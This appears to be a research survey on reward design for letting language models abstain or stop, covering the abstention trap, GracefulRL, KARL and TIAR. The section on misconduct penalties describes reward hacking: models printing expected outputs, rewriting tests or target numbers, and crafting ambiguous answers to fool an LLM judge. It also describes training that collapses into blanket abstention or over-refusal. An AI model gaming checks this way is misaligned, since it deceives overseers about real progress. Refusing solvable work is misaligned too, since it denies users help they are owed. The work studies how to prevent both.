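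When a group of sampled responses contains only errors and abstentions, any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for an error gives abstention a positive advantage. Early training therefore mostly pushes the model toward "I don't know" before it has had much chance to get better at answering. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap. If the model abstains on everything, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

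The push toward abstaining is correct on a question the model can't answer, but it does harm when it affects other questions. Che and colleagues show that if a model had a separate parameter for each question, ordinary policy-gradient training would settle close to the right decision on each one. But a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update from a hard question can also make the model less likely to answer an easy one.

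The analysis applies when always answering would score worse on average than always abstaining. For example, if a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, a model that is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 by always answering and 0 by always abstaining. As the model collapses into abstaining, its average training reward rises from −0.2 toward 0, so a developer who watches only that curve will think training is going well.

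The trap isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues used the same three reward values with GRPO and found that, as intended, abstention became more common in groups that held only errors and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. The outcome probably depends on how often the model already answers correctly and how well it can tell hard questions from easy ones. Training settings matter too, since *KARL* reports the worst collapse with the smallest batch size it tested.

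### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

Arora and colleagues prove that when a model stops too often, the training signal that would correct it weakens as the collapse proceeds, even though the model's occasional successes still earn the most. As before, $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Standard training tries to increase the expected reward $p_S + c\,p_F$ by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Their Proposition 1 states that as the probability $p_o$ of any one outcome approaches 1, the length of this gradient shrinks at least in proportion to $1 - p_o$.

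The proof starts from the fact that a model learns about an outcome only by producing it. Let $g_S$, $g_F$ and $g_E$ be the average directions in parameter space that make successes, fallbacks and errors more likely. The gradient of each probability is the probability times its direction, such as $p_S\,g_S$ for success. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero:

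$$p_S\,g_S + p_F\,g_F + p_E\,g_E = 0$$

Using this to eliminate $g_F$, the gradient of the expected reward becomes

$$(1-c)\,p_S\,g_S - c\,p_E\,g_E$$

Each term contains the probability of an outcome that a collapsed model rarely produces. Suppose the coding agent stops 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time, with $c = 0.4$. The coefficients are then 0.006 and 0.004. The gradient still points toward more successes and fewer errors, but the steps are tiny. The proof assumes that the directions have bounded length, which is a standard condition. GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, but this helps little because few groups contain one.

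Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from the original model. This is called a KL penalty because it measures the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty can pull a collapsed model back toward answering, but Che and colleagues show that this pull fades along with the reward gradient. If the model answers with probability $a$, both contain the factor $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Arora and colleagues tried a bonus for varied behavior in the maze, but no setting of it preserved any success.

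### An objective that keeps a usable gradient

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1 - p_E)$$

The first term favors success, and the second favors any outcome except an error. At $c = 0$ only success counts, and at $c = 1$ a fallback is as good as a success. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the objective gets much worse if the model stops succeeding.

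Proposition 2 states that the gradient of this objective doesn't vanish as the model approaches always stopping or always making errors. The gradient is

$$(1-c)\,g_S - c\,\frac{p_E}{1-p_E}\,g_E$$

Taking the logarithm divides the success term by $p_S$, which cancels the factor that made it vanish. For the agent that stops 98% of the time, the coefficient on success rises from 0.006 to 0.6. If errors dominate, the gradient becomes a weighted mix of the directions toward success and toward the fallback, and it also stays large enough to be useful. The proof assumes that some change to the parameters would still make success more likely. It also applies to the exact gradient, averaged over every possible attempt, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a finite group of attempts.

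The new objective also prefers somewhat different behavior. Suppose that each try at a bug succeeds with a fixed chance $q$, and the agent tries a fraction $a$ of the time. Then $p_S = aq$ and $p_E = a(1-q)$, and setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

$$a = \frac{1-c}{1-q}$$

or $a = 1$ if that number exceeds 1. The agent should always try when $q$ is at least $c$, which is the same break-even point as before. Below that point it should still try some of the time. With $c = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$, the best policy is to try 75% of the time, while the expected reward would favor always stopping. The extra attempts give the agent practice on bugs that it might learn to fix, but they also produce errors.

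The algorithm estimates this gradient by counting. For each task it samples $N$ attempts and counts the successes, $N_S$, and the fallbacks, $N_F$. It then assigns each attempt a weight made of two parts:

- a success gets $(1-c)/(N_S + \epsilon)$;
- a success or a fallback gets $c/(N_S + N_F + \epsilon)$.

An error gets nothing. The algorithm subtracts the group's average weight from each attempt's weight and uses the result in place of GRPO's advantage. The constant $\epsilon$ can be zero. For the same groups of eight as before, with $\epsilon = 0$, the results are:

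| Group of eight | $c$ | Success | Stop | Each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stop, seven errors | 0.1 | – | +0.088 | −0.013 |
| One stop, seven errors | 0.9 | – | +0.788 | −0.113 |
| One success, one stop, six errors | 0.1 | +0.825 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| One success, one stop, six errors | 0.4 | +0.675 | +0.075 | −0.125 |

The scale differs from GRPO's, so weights can be compared only within this table. Stopping among seven errors now gets nine times as much weight at $c = 0.9$ as at $c = 0.1$. In the last row, the success gets nine times the weight of the stop, compared with less than four times under GRPO. Successes share a fixed total of $1-c$, so each one counts for more when there are fewer of them.

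A single lucky success can therefore dominate an update and make training noisy. Setting $\epsilon$ above zero reduces this noise but adds some bias. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, the first part of a lone success's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Arora and colleagues used $\epsilon = 1$ for mathematics, where they could run relatively few training steps.

GracefulRL still depends on sampling some successes. If all eight attempts stop, they get equal weights and the update is zero, as under GRPO. If a group contains stops and errors but no success, the first part of the weight contributes nothing and the update favors stopping. Larger groups are more likely to include a success. In the maze with $c = 0.8$, GracefulRL collapsed to the fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but still succeeded sometimes with 64. With enough attempts, it avoided the collapses that standard training produced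 in mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper.

### Changing when the reward is available

Other remedies keep the standard algorithm and change the reward. *KARL*, for example, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. Abstaining earns +1 if no response in the group is correct, and −1 if at least one is. The model can therefore gain from abstaining only on questions it currently seems unable to answer, and these questions change as the model improves.

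This design has no adjustable $c$, so the group size partly determines how cautious the model becomes. If the model attempts a question in every response and gets it right 10% of the time, at least one correct answer appears in 34% of groups of four, 57% of groups of eight and 81% of groups of sixteen. Small groups therefore often make questions the model can sometimes answer look unanswerable. *KARL* does report lower accuracy with groups of four than with groups of eight, though no further gain with sixteen.

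The rule doesn't remove the abstention trap, because it still rewards abstaining in groups with only errors and abstentions. *KARL* therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with only errors and abstentions have no effect. The other half use the conditional reward, so the model doesn't forget how to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the conditional reward, which turns the remaining errors into abstentions. The first stage needed both rewards. Accuracy was lowest without the simple reward. With only the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

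*KARL* also reports a way for models to exploit a three-way reward. When a language model judge decided whether each response was correct, incorrect or an abstention, training encouraged ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model being trained avoided the penalty for errors either way. *KARL* addresses this by searching for phrases like "I don't know" first and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

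### Tying the reward to the success rate

Standard training sometimes worked in the maze when $c$ was below the agent's success rate, so Arora and colleagues also tried adjusting $c$ during training to keep it at a fixed fraction of the current success rate. An agent that rarely succeeds then gets little for stopping. In mathematics, this caused the opposite failure. The smaller of two models almost stopped abstaining after about 260 steps. The larger one abstained on roughly 30% of attempts for a while, then abruptly stopped around step 850. This probably happened partly because abstentions count as attempts without success, so when a model abstains more, its measured success rate falls, and the reward for abstaining falls with it.

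*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) estimates the success rate separately for each question and rewards abstention more when that rate is low. If a correct answer earns +1 and an error −1, the reward for abstaining is $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers that are correct. But using this reward directly in GRPO also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of the other responses. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.71 lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.33 to 1.90. This weakens the training signal from correct answers on hard questions, where they are rare and most useful.

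Pan and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantages with the original rewards and then adding $1 - 2\hat{p}$ only to the abstention's advantage. The correct answer's advantage stays at 2.33, and the abstention's rises from 0.90 to 1.61. In their test of the direct version, accuracy fell by only 0.76 percentage points, and each result came from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. Their fix also adds 1 to the abstention's advantage when every attempted answer is wrong, which would strengthen the incentive that leads to the abstention trap.

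### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO has a general problem with multiple rewards because it sums them before calculating the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the resulting advantage follows the reward with the larger variance, at least when the rewards are uncorrelated. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more, and one model trained with GRPO eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Several recent methods address this problem by calculating a separate advantage for each reward and then adding the advantages up.

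Summing rewards before normalizing them also discards information. Suppose an agent can earn one point for fixing a bug and another for reporting honestly, and a group has two attempts. Liu and colleagues show that GRPO gives the better attempt the same advantage whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. If each reward is normalized separately, the better attempt gets twice the advantage when it earns both points as when it earns only one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards that have the same sum.

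The effect of a fallback reward depends on where $c$ enters the calculation. In the group with one success, one stop and six errors, success and stopping can be treated as separate rewards. One attempt in eight earns each reward, so each normalizes to +2.65 for that attempt and −0.38 for the others. If the algorithm adds the two, the success and the stop both get 2.27, whatever the value of $c$. This happens in Ichihara and colleagues' method, which is designed to ignore the scale of each reward. Ignoring scale is useful when the scales are arbitrary, but here the designer chose $c$ deliberately to set the scale of the fallback reward.

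Liu and colleagues instead multiply each normalized advantage by a weight before adding. With $c$ as the weight on stopping, a stop among seven errors gets 0.26 at $c = 0.1$ and 2.38 at $c = 0.9$, so the size counts again. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of fixing the bug and $c = 0.05$, the average advantage of stopping becomes about −0.10, which is the right direction. (Their method also rescales the advantages across the whole batch of tasks, which doesn't change their relative sizes.)

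Reducing a reward's weight doesn't always reduce its influence as intended. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for correct mathematics and for short responses, it learned the easier goal of brevity first, at the expense of accuracy. Reducing the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better, and combining this with normalizing each reward separately raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%. But this approach can't be used for a fallback reward, which has to be available after a failure.

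Separate normalization also leaves the model with a single set of parameters. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that separate normalization still implicitly weights the rewards, and that updates for conflicting goals can still interfere with each other. Fixing a bug and stopping always conflict, because an attempt can't do both.

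## Experiments that reward stopping or abstaining

Several research groups have trained models with a reward for stopping and then counted how often the models succeeded, stopped or made errors. Values of $c$ below use a scale where success earns 1 and an error earns 0, so the common scheme of +1 for success, 0 for stopping and −1 for an error appears as $c = 0.5$.

The best way to measure how much a reward for stopping lowers a model's success rate is to compare the model with one trained the same way without that reward. Comparing it with the same model before training can understate the loss, because training usually improves performance, and a model that only keeps its old success rate may have missed that improvement.

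### Giving up in a maze

Arora and colleagues used a small network, with 4 million parameters, for their maze experiments. The agent had 50 steps to cross a 15-by-15 grid, and hitting a wall or running out of steps counted as an error. Every maze could be solved within the limit, so a skilled agent would never need the safe square. The researchers first trained the network briefly on example routes to the goal and to the safe square, after which it succeeded about 20% of the time.

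They then ran ordinary policy-gradient training (RLOO) with different rewards $c$ for reaching the safe square. At $c = 0.1$, the agent stopped using the safe square and kept trying for the goal, making many errors. At 0.2, it still succeeded sometimes, but progress soon leveled off and it went to the safe square most of the time. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it quickly learned to always go to the safe square.

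The break-even rule roughly predicts this from the agent's starting success rate, which could have risen with practice. GracefulRL, the objective designed to prevent such collapses, reached higher success with fewer errors than two stronger baselines over 20,000 training steps and three repetitions. One baseline tied $c$ to the current success rate, and the other was a policy-gradient method designed to escape this kind of trap.

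### Abstaining on mathematics problems

The same researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems or answer "I don't know". They trained each model on five values of $c$ at once, from 0 to 0.8. A sentence after each problem indicated the value, and these sentences ranged from an instruction to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Kalai and colleagues similarly proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question, but as a number.

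On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the larger model got 79.1% wrong when told to always attempt an answer. With the most cautious instruction, it got 8.9% wrong and its success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower, so it avoided about 23 errors for each correct answer it lost. Since at most 20.9% of its answers were correct when it always attempted one, it lost at least one in seven of its correct answers under the cautious instruction. It also abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

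These results also show that GracefulRL doesn't simply maximize the stated reward. At $c = 0.8$, always abstaining would earn 0.80 per problem. The model's results on AIME come to at most

$$0.178 + 0.8 \times 0.733 \approx 0.76$$

so it attempted more problems than the reward alone would justify. This fits GracefulRL's objective, which favors some attempts even below the break-even point. The small loss of success is therefore partly a result of the changed objective. With ordinary RLOO training and $c = 0.4$, the smaller model ended up abstaining on every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% correct and 58% abstentions.

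Even with a reward for abstaining, the model's mathematics success rate on AIME generally rose during training at all five values of $c$. But the 3.1-point figure comes from comparing the same model under two instructions, so it can't show whether joint training made the model worse at all five settings.

Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with a method that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. That method reduces the reward by the squared gap between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The researchers made the model abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. GracefulRL achieved higher success at lower error rates. With the confidence reward, the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell while its confidence estimates kept improving. The secondary reward seems to have displaced some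 of the primary one, even though the model could earn both on the same problem.

The caution that models learned through GracefulRL also carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Its F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. The larger model's average F1 rose from 0.472 with the instruction for $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 with the instruction for $c = 0.8$. A standard instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.590.

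### Late gambles in Minesweeper

In Minesweeper, an agent makes a series of decisions that it can't undo. Arora and colleagues used 6-by-6 boards with six hidden mines, and the agent chooses one cell per turn. Opening every safe cell is a success, and hitting a mine is an error. Reaching the turn limit without doing either counts as the fallback, which the agent can reach safely by choosing cells that are already open. A solver had confirmed that each board could be finished by logic alone.

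The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a limit of 8 turns and tested it on 500 new boards with a limit of 12. The baseline, MaxRL, has the same objective as GracefulRL with $c = 0$.

| Method | $c$ | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
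| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without a fallback reward, the agent made most of its errors in the second half of the game. Arora and colleagues attribute this to gambling. Suppose one turn is left, and a guess would finish the board 20% of the time and otherwise hit a mine. If a safe finish earns nothing, the guess is worth 0.2 and the safe move 0. With a fallback reward of $c = 0.5$, the safe move is worth 0.5, so the agent should take it. The agent trained with this reward made far fewer errors near the end, including on the last turn.

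This is the most direct evidence from these experiments about what an agent does once success looks unlikely. A coding agent near the end of its budget has a similar choice between handing over unfinished work and submitting a guess. But the researchers inferred the gambling from the timing of errors, which also included moves in an invalid format. The agent with the fallback reward may also have reached the late turns in better positions because it played better throughout.

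The rise in success from 67.4% to 77.4% is more surprising, because a reward for stopping should normally reduce success. The fallback rate was almost the same in the two runs, so on balance the reward replaced errors with successes. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely leads the agent to positions that are easier to finish from. In Minesweeper, both the fallback and winning require avoiding mines, whereas an agent that heads for the safe square in the maze gets no practice at reaching the goal. A fallback reward may therefore increase success when the fallback and the task require the same skill. The evidence for this is weak, since each value of $c$ had only one training run and success didn't rise at 0.25.

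### Answering factual questions

*KARL* compares three reward schemes on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 of these questions and tested them on others. The success-only scheme rewarded only correct answers, the fixed scheme used rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and KARL's scheme rewarded abstaining only when no sampled answer was correct.

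| Training | Llama right | Llama abstained | Llama wrong | Qwen right | Qwen abstained | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Success only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Fixed, $c = 0.5$ | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL's scheme made both models more accurate than they were before training. However, Llama was 13.6 points less accurate with KARL's scheme than with success-only training, and 21.4 points less accurate with the fixed scheme, but both schemes greatly reduced errors.

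The training method with the highest average score depends on $c$, the value of an abstention. For Llama, success-only training scores highest when $c$ is below about 0.33, KARL between 0.33 and 0.6, and the fixed scheme above 0.6. For Qwen, the boundaries are about 0.22 and 0.43. The fixed scheme therefore beats KARL on Qwen at $c = 0.5$, the value built into the scheme, even though Qwen abstained on 83% of the questions under it. Abstaining this often can be the right result if errors are harmful enough.

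The caution also extended to tasks outside the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, the fixed scheme lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, and the model abstained on 28.1% of the problems. KARL's scheme lowered accuracy only to 62.5%. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems that the model mostly solved already, accuracy rose slightly under both schemes.

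### Why the cost in accuracy varies

Wei and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with the same version of Llama and the same fixed rewards. They trained the model on CRAG, another benchmark of factual questions, and also tested it on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, its accuracy went from 43.9% to 43.8%, while errors fell from 49.2% to 30.9%. Success-only training reached 47.4% accuracy, so by that comparison the reward for abstaining lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 21.4 in *KARL*.

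Neither model size nor the reward value can explain this difference, because both were the same. Part of the explanation is that success-only training raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions by 17.6 points when the training questions came from the same benchmark, but by only 3.5 points when they came from CRAG. The fixed reward lost this improvement in both cases, and the loss was much larger in the first. Wei and colleagues also let their models reason before answering, while the models in *KARL* had to answer immediately in at most 64 tokens (pieces of text). Reasoning first may help a model judge whether it knows the answer, but neither group tested this.

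Model size doesn't seem to matter much by itself. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, using the fixed rewards and questions that came with retrieved web pages. Training changed accuracy on CRAG by between −7.0 and +7.8 points, with no steady trend by size. The one large loss was in Qwen2.5-3B, which before training had been right on just under half of the questions it attempted. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.9 points, and the 70-billion-parameter one lost 0.6.

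The effect of the reward value depends on how accurate the model already is. Wei and colleagues varied it for Llama-3.1-8B and got 57.7% right at $c = 0.25$, 56.6% at 0.5 and 50.5% at 0.75. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. They found a much sharper change in one of the two.

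| $c$ | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted, and Qwen on 71%. Granite's behavior changed abruptly between $c = 0.375$ and $c = 0.5$, and its success rate lies between those values. Qwen's success rate was above every tested value of $c$, and it kept answering most questions. The break-even rule predicts this pattern for models that can barely tell which questions they will get right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 100% and 41% abstention is far too large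 for that.

The same relationship appears across the three studies. All results below used a fixed $c = 0.5$. The Natural Questions results come from *KARL*, the CRAG results from Wei and colleagues, and the medical results from Jha and colleagues. The third column gives the share of attempted answers that were right before training, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Questions | Right when it answered, before | Right overall, before | Right overall, after | Abstained, after |
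|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 34% | 23.0% | 11.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, no web pages | 39% | 30.6% | 24.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 41% | 38.7% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, no web pages | 47% | 40.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Medical exams | 48% | 44.8% | 15.0% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG, with web pages | 53% | 48.8% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
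| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG, with web pages | 56% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Medical exams | 71% | 65.4% | 55.7% | 16% |

Apart from Granite, the models that started out more accurate generally abstained less after training. Accuracy fell in all five cases where the model had been right less than half the time when it answered, and it rose in two of the three others. How the starting success rate compares with $c$ therefore explains more than model size does. It doesn't explain everything, because the studies also differ in their training methods and prompts. Question format probably matters too. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that stops guessing on a multiple-choice exam loses correct answers even if its knowledge is unchanged.

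Training relies on the scorer's measure of the success rate, which can be wrong. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama ended up abstaining on about 96% of questions and getting none right. Such a check probably rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so trying to answer earns less reward than it should. A coding agent whose tests reject valid fixes might learn to give up for the same reason.

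If the success rate matters this much, it makes sense to adjust the reward for each question, as Pan and colleagues do in TIAR. They compared this method with the fixed rewards on AbstentionBench. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average accuracy with both (72.6% and 72.7%), and TIAR had a higher F1 score on only 17 of the 31 datasets and subsets. These results come from one run of 20 steps on 656 training questions. The experiment also had no untrained or success-only model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much rewarding abstention hurts performance.

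### Models that never learn to stop

Some models had the opposite problem and never learned to use the fallback. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems. It initially said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of them, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. With $c = 0.375$, training raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained.

They tried to fix this by teaching the model to abstain before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the fine-tuning answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with $c = 0.25$, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. It made fewer errors than with reinforcement learning alone, but its accuracy was barely half as high. The fine-tuning probably caused the drop in accuracy, because the reward for abstaining was smaller than in the run that reached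 66%.

On the medical questions, another kind of preparation made the model's abstention rate almost insensitive to the size of the reward. The researchers fine-tuned Granite on data in which they had changed the answer to "I don't know" only for questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 4 to 8% of questions at every tested value of $c$ from 0.25 to 0.55. Without this preparation, it had abstained on 78% at $c = 0.5$.

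The difficulty of the training tasks also matters. In one *KARL* test, Llama trained only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time. Afterward it abstained on just 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. Training on questions it got right only about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the usual mix, with 43.0% right and 18.4% wrong. By analogy, a coding agent that trains only on bugs it can fix probably won't learn to say it is stuck.

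### From short tasks to coding agents

The fallback was easy to recognize in all of these experiments. A program or a language model can look for "I don't know", the maze environment tracks the agent's position, and Minesweeper records whether the agent has hit a mine. It is harder to check a coding agent's claim that it has undone its edits. The agent might leave a file changed or describe its progress incorrectly, and a scorer that doesn't check for these errors would still give it the fallback reward.

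The tasks were also short. Arora and colleagues tested no coding agents, and their longest games lasted 12 turns. An agent on a long task has many more chances to stop and may start with a much lower success rate, which could make a collapse more likely at the same $c$. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining for only one model.

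None of these experiments tested whether a reward for stopping reduces cheating. The agents could guess, but they had no flawed test to exploit and no monitor to evade.

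## Experiments that penalize misconduct while keeping another reward

In other experiments, models can break a rule or hack the tests, and the training program reduces the reward when it detects this. The penalty's effect depends largely on how much reward a penalized attempt still receives compared with an honest one.

### Penalties with nothing else to earn

Li and Shi observed the inaction trap most clearly with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five signals, using three runs for each. All three runs with only a penalty for rejected steps ended in the trap. When they added a credit for desired steps, one run recovered completely but the other two still collapsed. All the signals without a penalty kept the model proving theorems. The most consistent was a credit for progress that the model received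 only if it finished the proof.

A second reward therefore doesn't reliably stop an agent from doing nothing. Li and Shi's full method combines their penalties and credits with the reward for completing the task, and starts from a few scripted examples of compliant behavior. An agent that does nothing avoids the penalty but earns neither the credit nor the task reward.

The experiments tested this method on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on the task reward solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. The full method kept success high and almost eliminated violations in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the credit and the scripted examples, results varied a lot between runs.

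A more realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark where an agent types real commands into a computer system, and penalized destructive commands such as deleting a whole directory. The penalized agent committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. It also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. But the two agents completed only 9.7% and 12.2% of the tasks, a difference within the noise, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's success rate.

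In another experiment, Li and Shi gave an 8-billion-parameter model software bugs that were far too hard for it, so it could earn almost no reward for solving them. With only this task reward, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. When they added credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for careless moves, the number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. The model ran the tests about 8 and 13 times per episode in those runs, but still solved essentially no bugs. Li and Shi see this as better engineering discipline and note that the penalized behaviors also became rarer. They acknowledge that some of the increase follows directly from rewarding tests and edits. An agent that ran tests only to collect the credit might behave in much the same way.

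There is also some evidence that the extra signals can distort the agent's behavior. On a series of file-editing tasks, leaving them in place after the agent had learned the rules made its episodes longer and its behavior overly compliant. In simulated airline customer service, training with generic rules, such as confirming before a risky action, led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether. Using rules about steps the task already required, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this, but the agent still did no better on average than with the task reward alone.

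### How much a caught hacker keeps

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested several sizes of penalty for hacking. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competitive programming problems, giving it up to three turns per problem and feedback from visible tests in between. The reward was

$$R - w\,m$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the monitor's score from 0 (honest) to 1 (a hack), and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The typical hack was to print the expected outputs without computing them.

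The prompt told the model that printing these outputs counted as success, so its hacking rate is weak evidence of how often models hack spontaneously. With a neutral prompt, the untrained model took such shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. For the runs below, half of the training problems also had a wrong answer in their visible tests, so only a hack could pass them. The researchers measured behavior on 60 other problems with correct tests. The second column shows the average reward that a hack still earns if it passes the tests.

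| Penalty weight | Reward left to a hack | Hacks among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | far below 0 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At a weight of 0.5, the penalty had almost no effect, even though the monitor gave hacks an average score of 0.88. A hack still earned 0.56 after the deduction, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. GRPO can make this worse, because the size of the hack's remaining reward has no effect when every other attempt in its group fails with the same score.

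The larger penalties didn't make the model give up on the problems, at least in these 120-step runs. Honest passes more than tripled, and the share of attempts that produced an honest solution which also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 5.8% to 15.6%. Apparently, the model had been hacking some problems that it could solve honestly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed the same pattern with a weight of 10. Hacks fell from 95.9% to 4.0% of its passing solutions, and honest passes rose from 3.8% to 37.6% of attempts.

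With a weight of 1, the outcome depended on the monitor. After longer training, hacks disappeared from the evaluations with the monitor in the table. A second monitor gave hacks lower scores, so they still earned an average reward of 0.33 and made up half of the passing solutions. This roughly fits the incentives. Under effective penalties, an honest attempt passed about a fifth to a third of the time, so its expected reward was higher than 0.11 but may not have been higher than 0.33. The results with a weight of 0.5 fit less well, because the second monitor left hacks with more reward than the first did, yet fewer of them occurred (52.5%). Jiang and colleagues couldn't explain why.

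Another experiment found that small deductions can work. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models a Countdown puzzle in one file and a test of the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle, or hack it by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that everything passed. A real solution earned 1, a failure 0, and a hack $1 - p$, where the deduction $p$ was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest deduction, a hack earned more than an honest failure. The full training reward also had a basic component for format.

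Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96% of the puzzles. All three deductions brought the rate below 20%, and larger deductions lowered it more. The model's real success rate recovered and kept improving during training.

The likely reason is that this model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. When the researchers removed all examples of hacking from its earlier fine-tuning data, it reached a real success rate of about 78%, so honest attempts could eventually earn about as much on average as a hack that kept 0.75. Frequent success also lowers a hack's advantage under GRPO. If a group of eight has six real solutions, one failure and one hack that keeps 0.5, the hack's advantage is about −0.9. If the same hack appears among seven failures, its advantage is +2.65. The deduction needed to discourage hacking therefore depends on how often the model succeeds honestly.

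Detection was also easier than in most real tasks. Every hack required changing a file in a forbidden way, so a program could catch all of them by comparing the files before and after. On a task where some hacks look like ordinary code, the average reward for hacking would be higher than $1-p$.

The effect of the penalty partly carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks, such as programs with copied answers. Training on the puzzles without a penalty had raised this share from 3% to 38%. Increasing the penalty lowered it to 15%, still five times the original rate. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder benchmark, the share fell from 14% to 3%.

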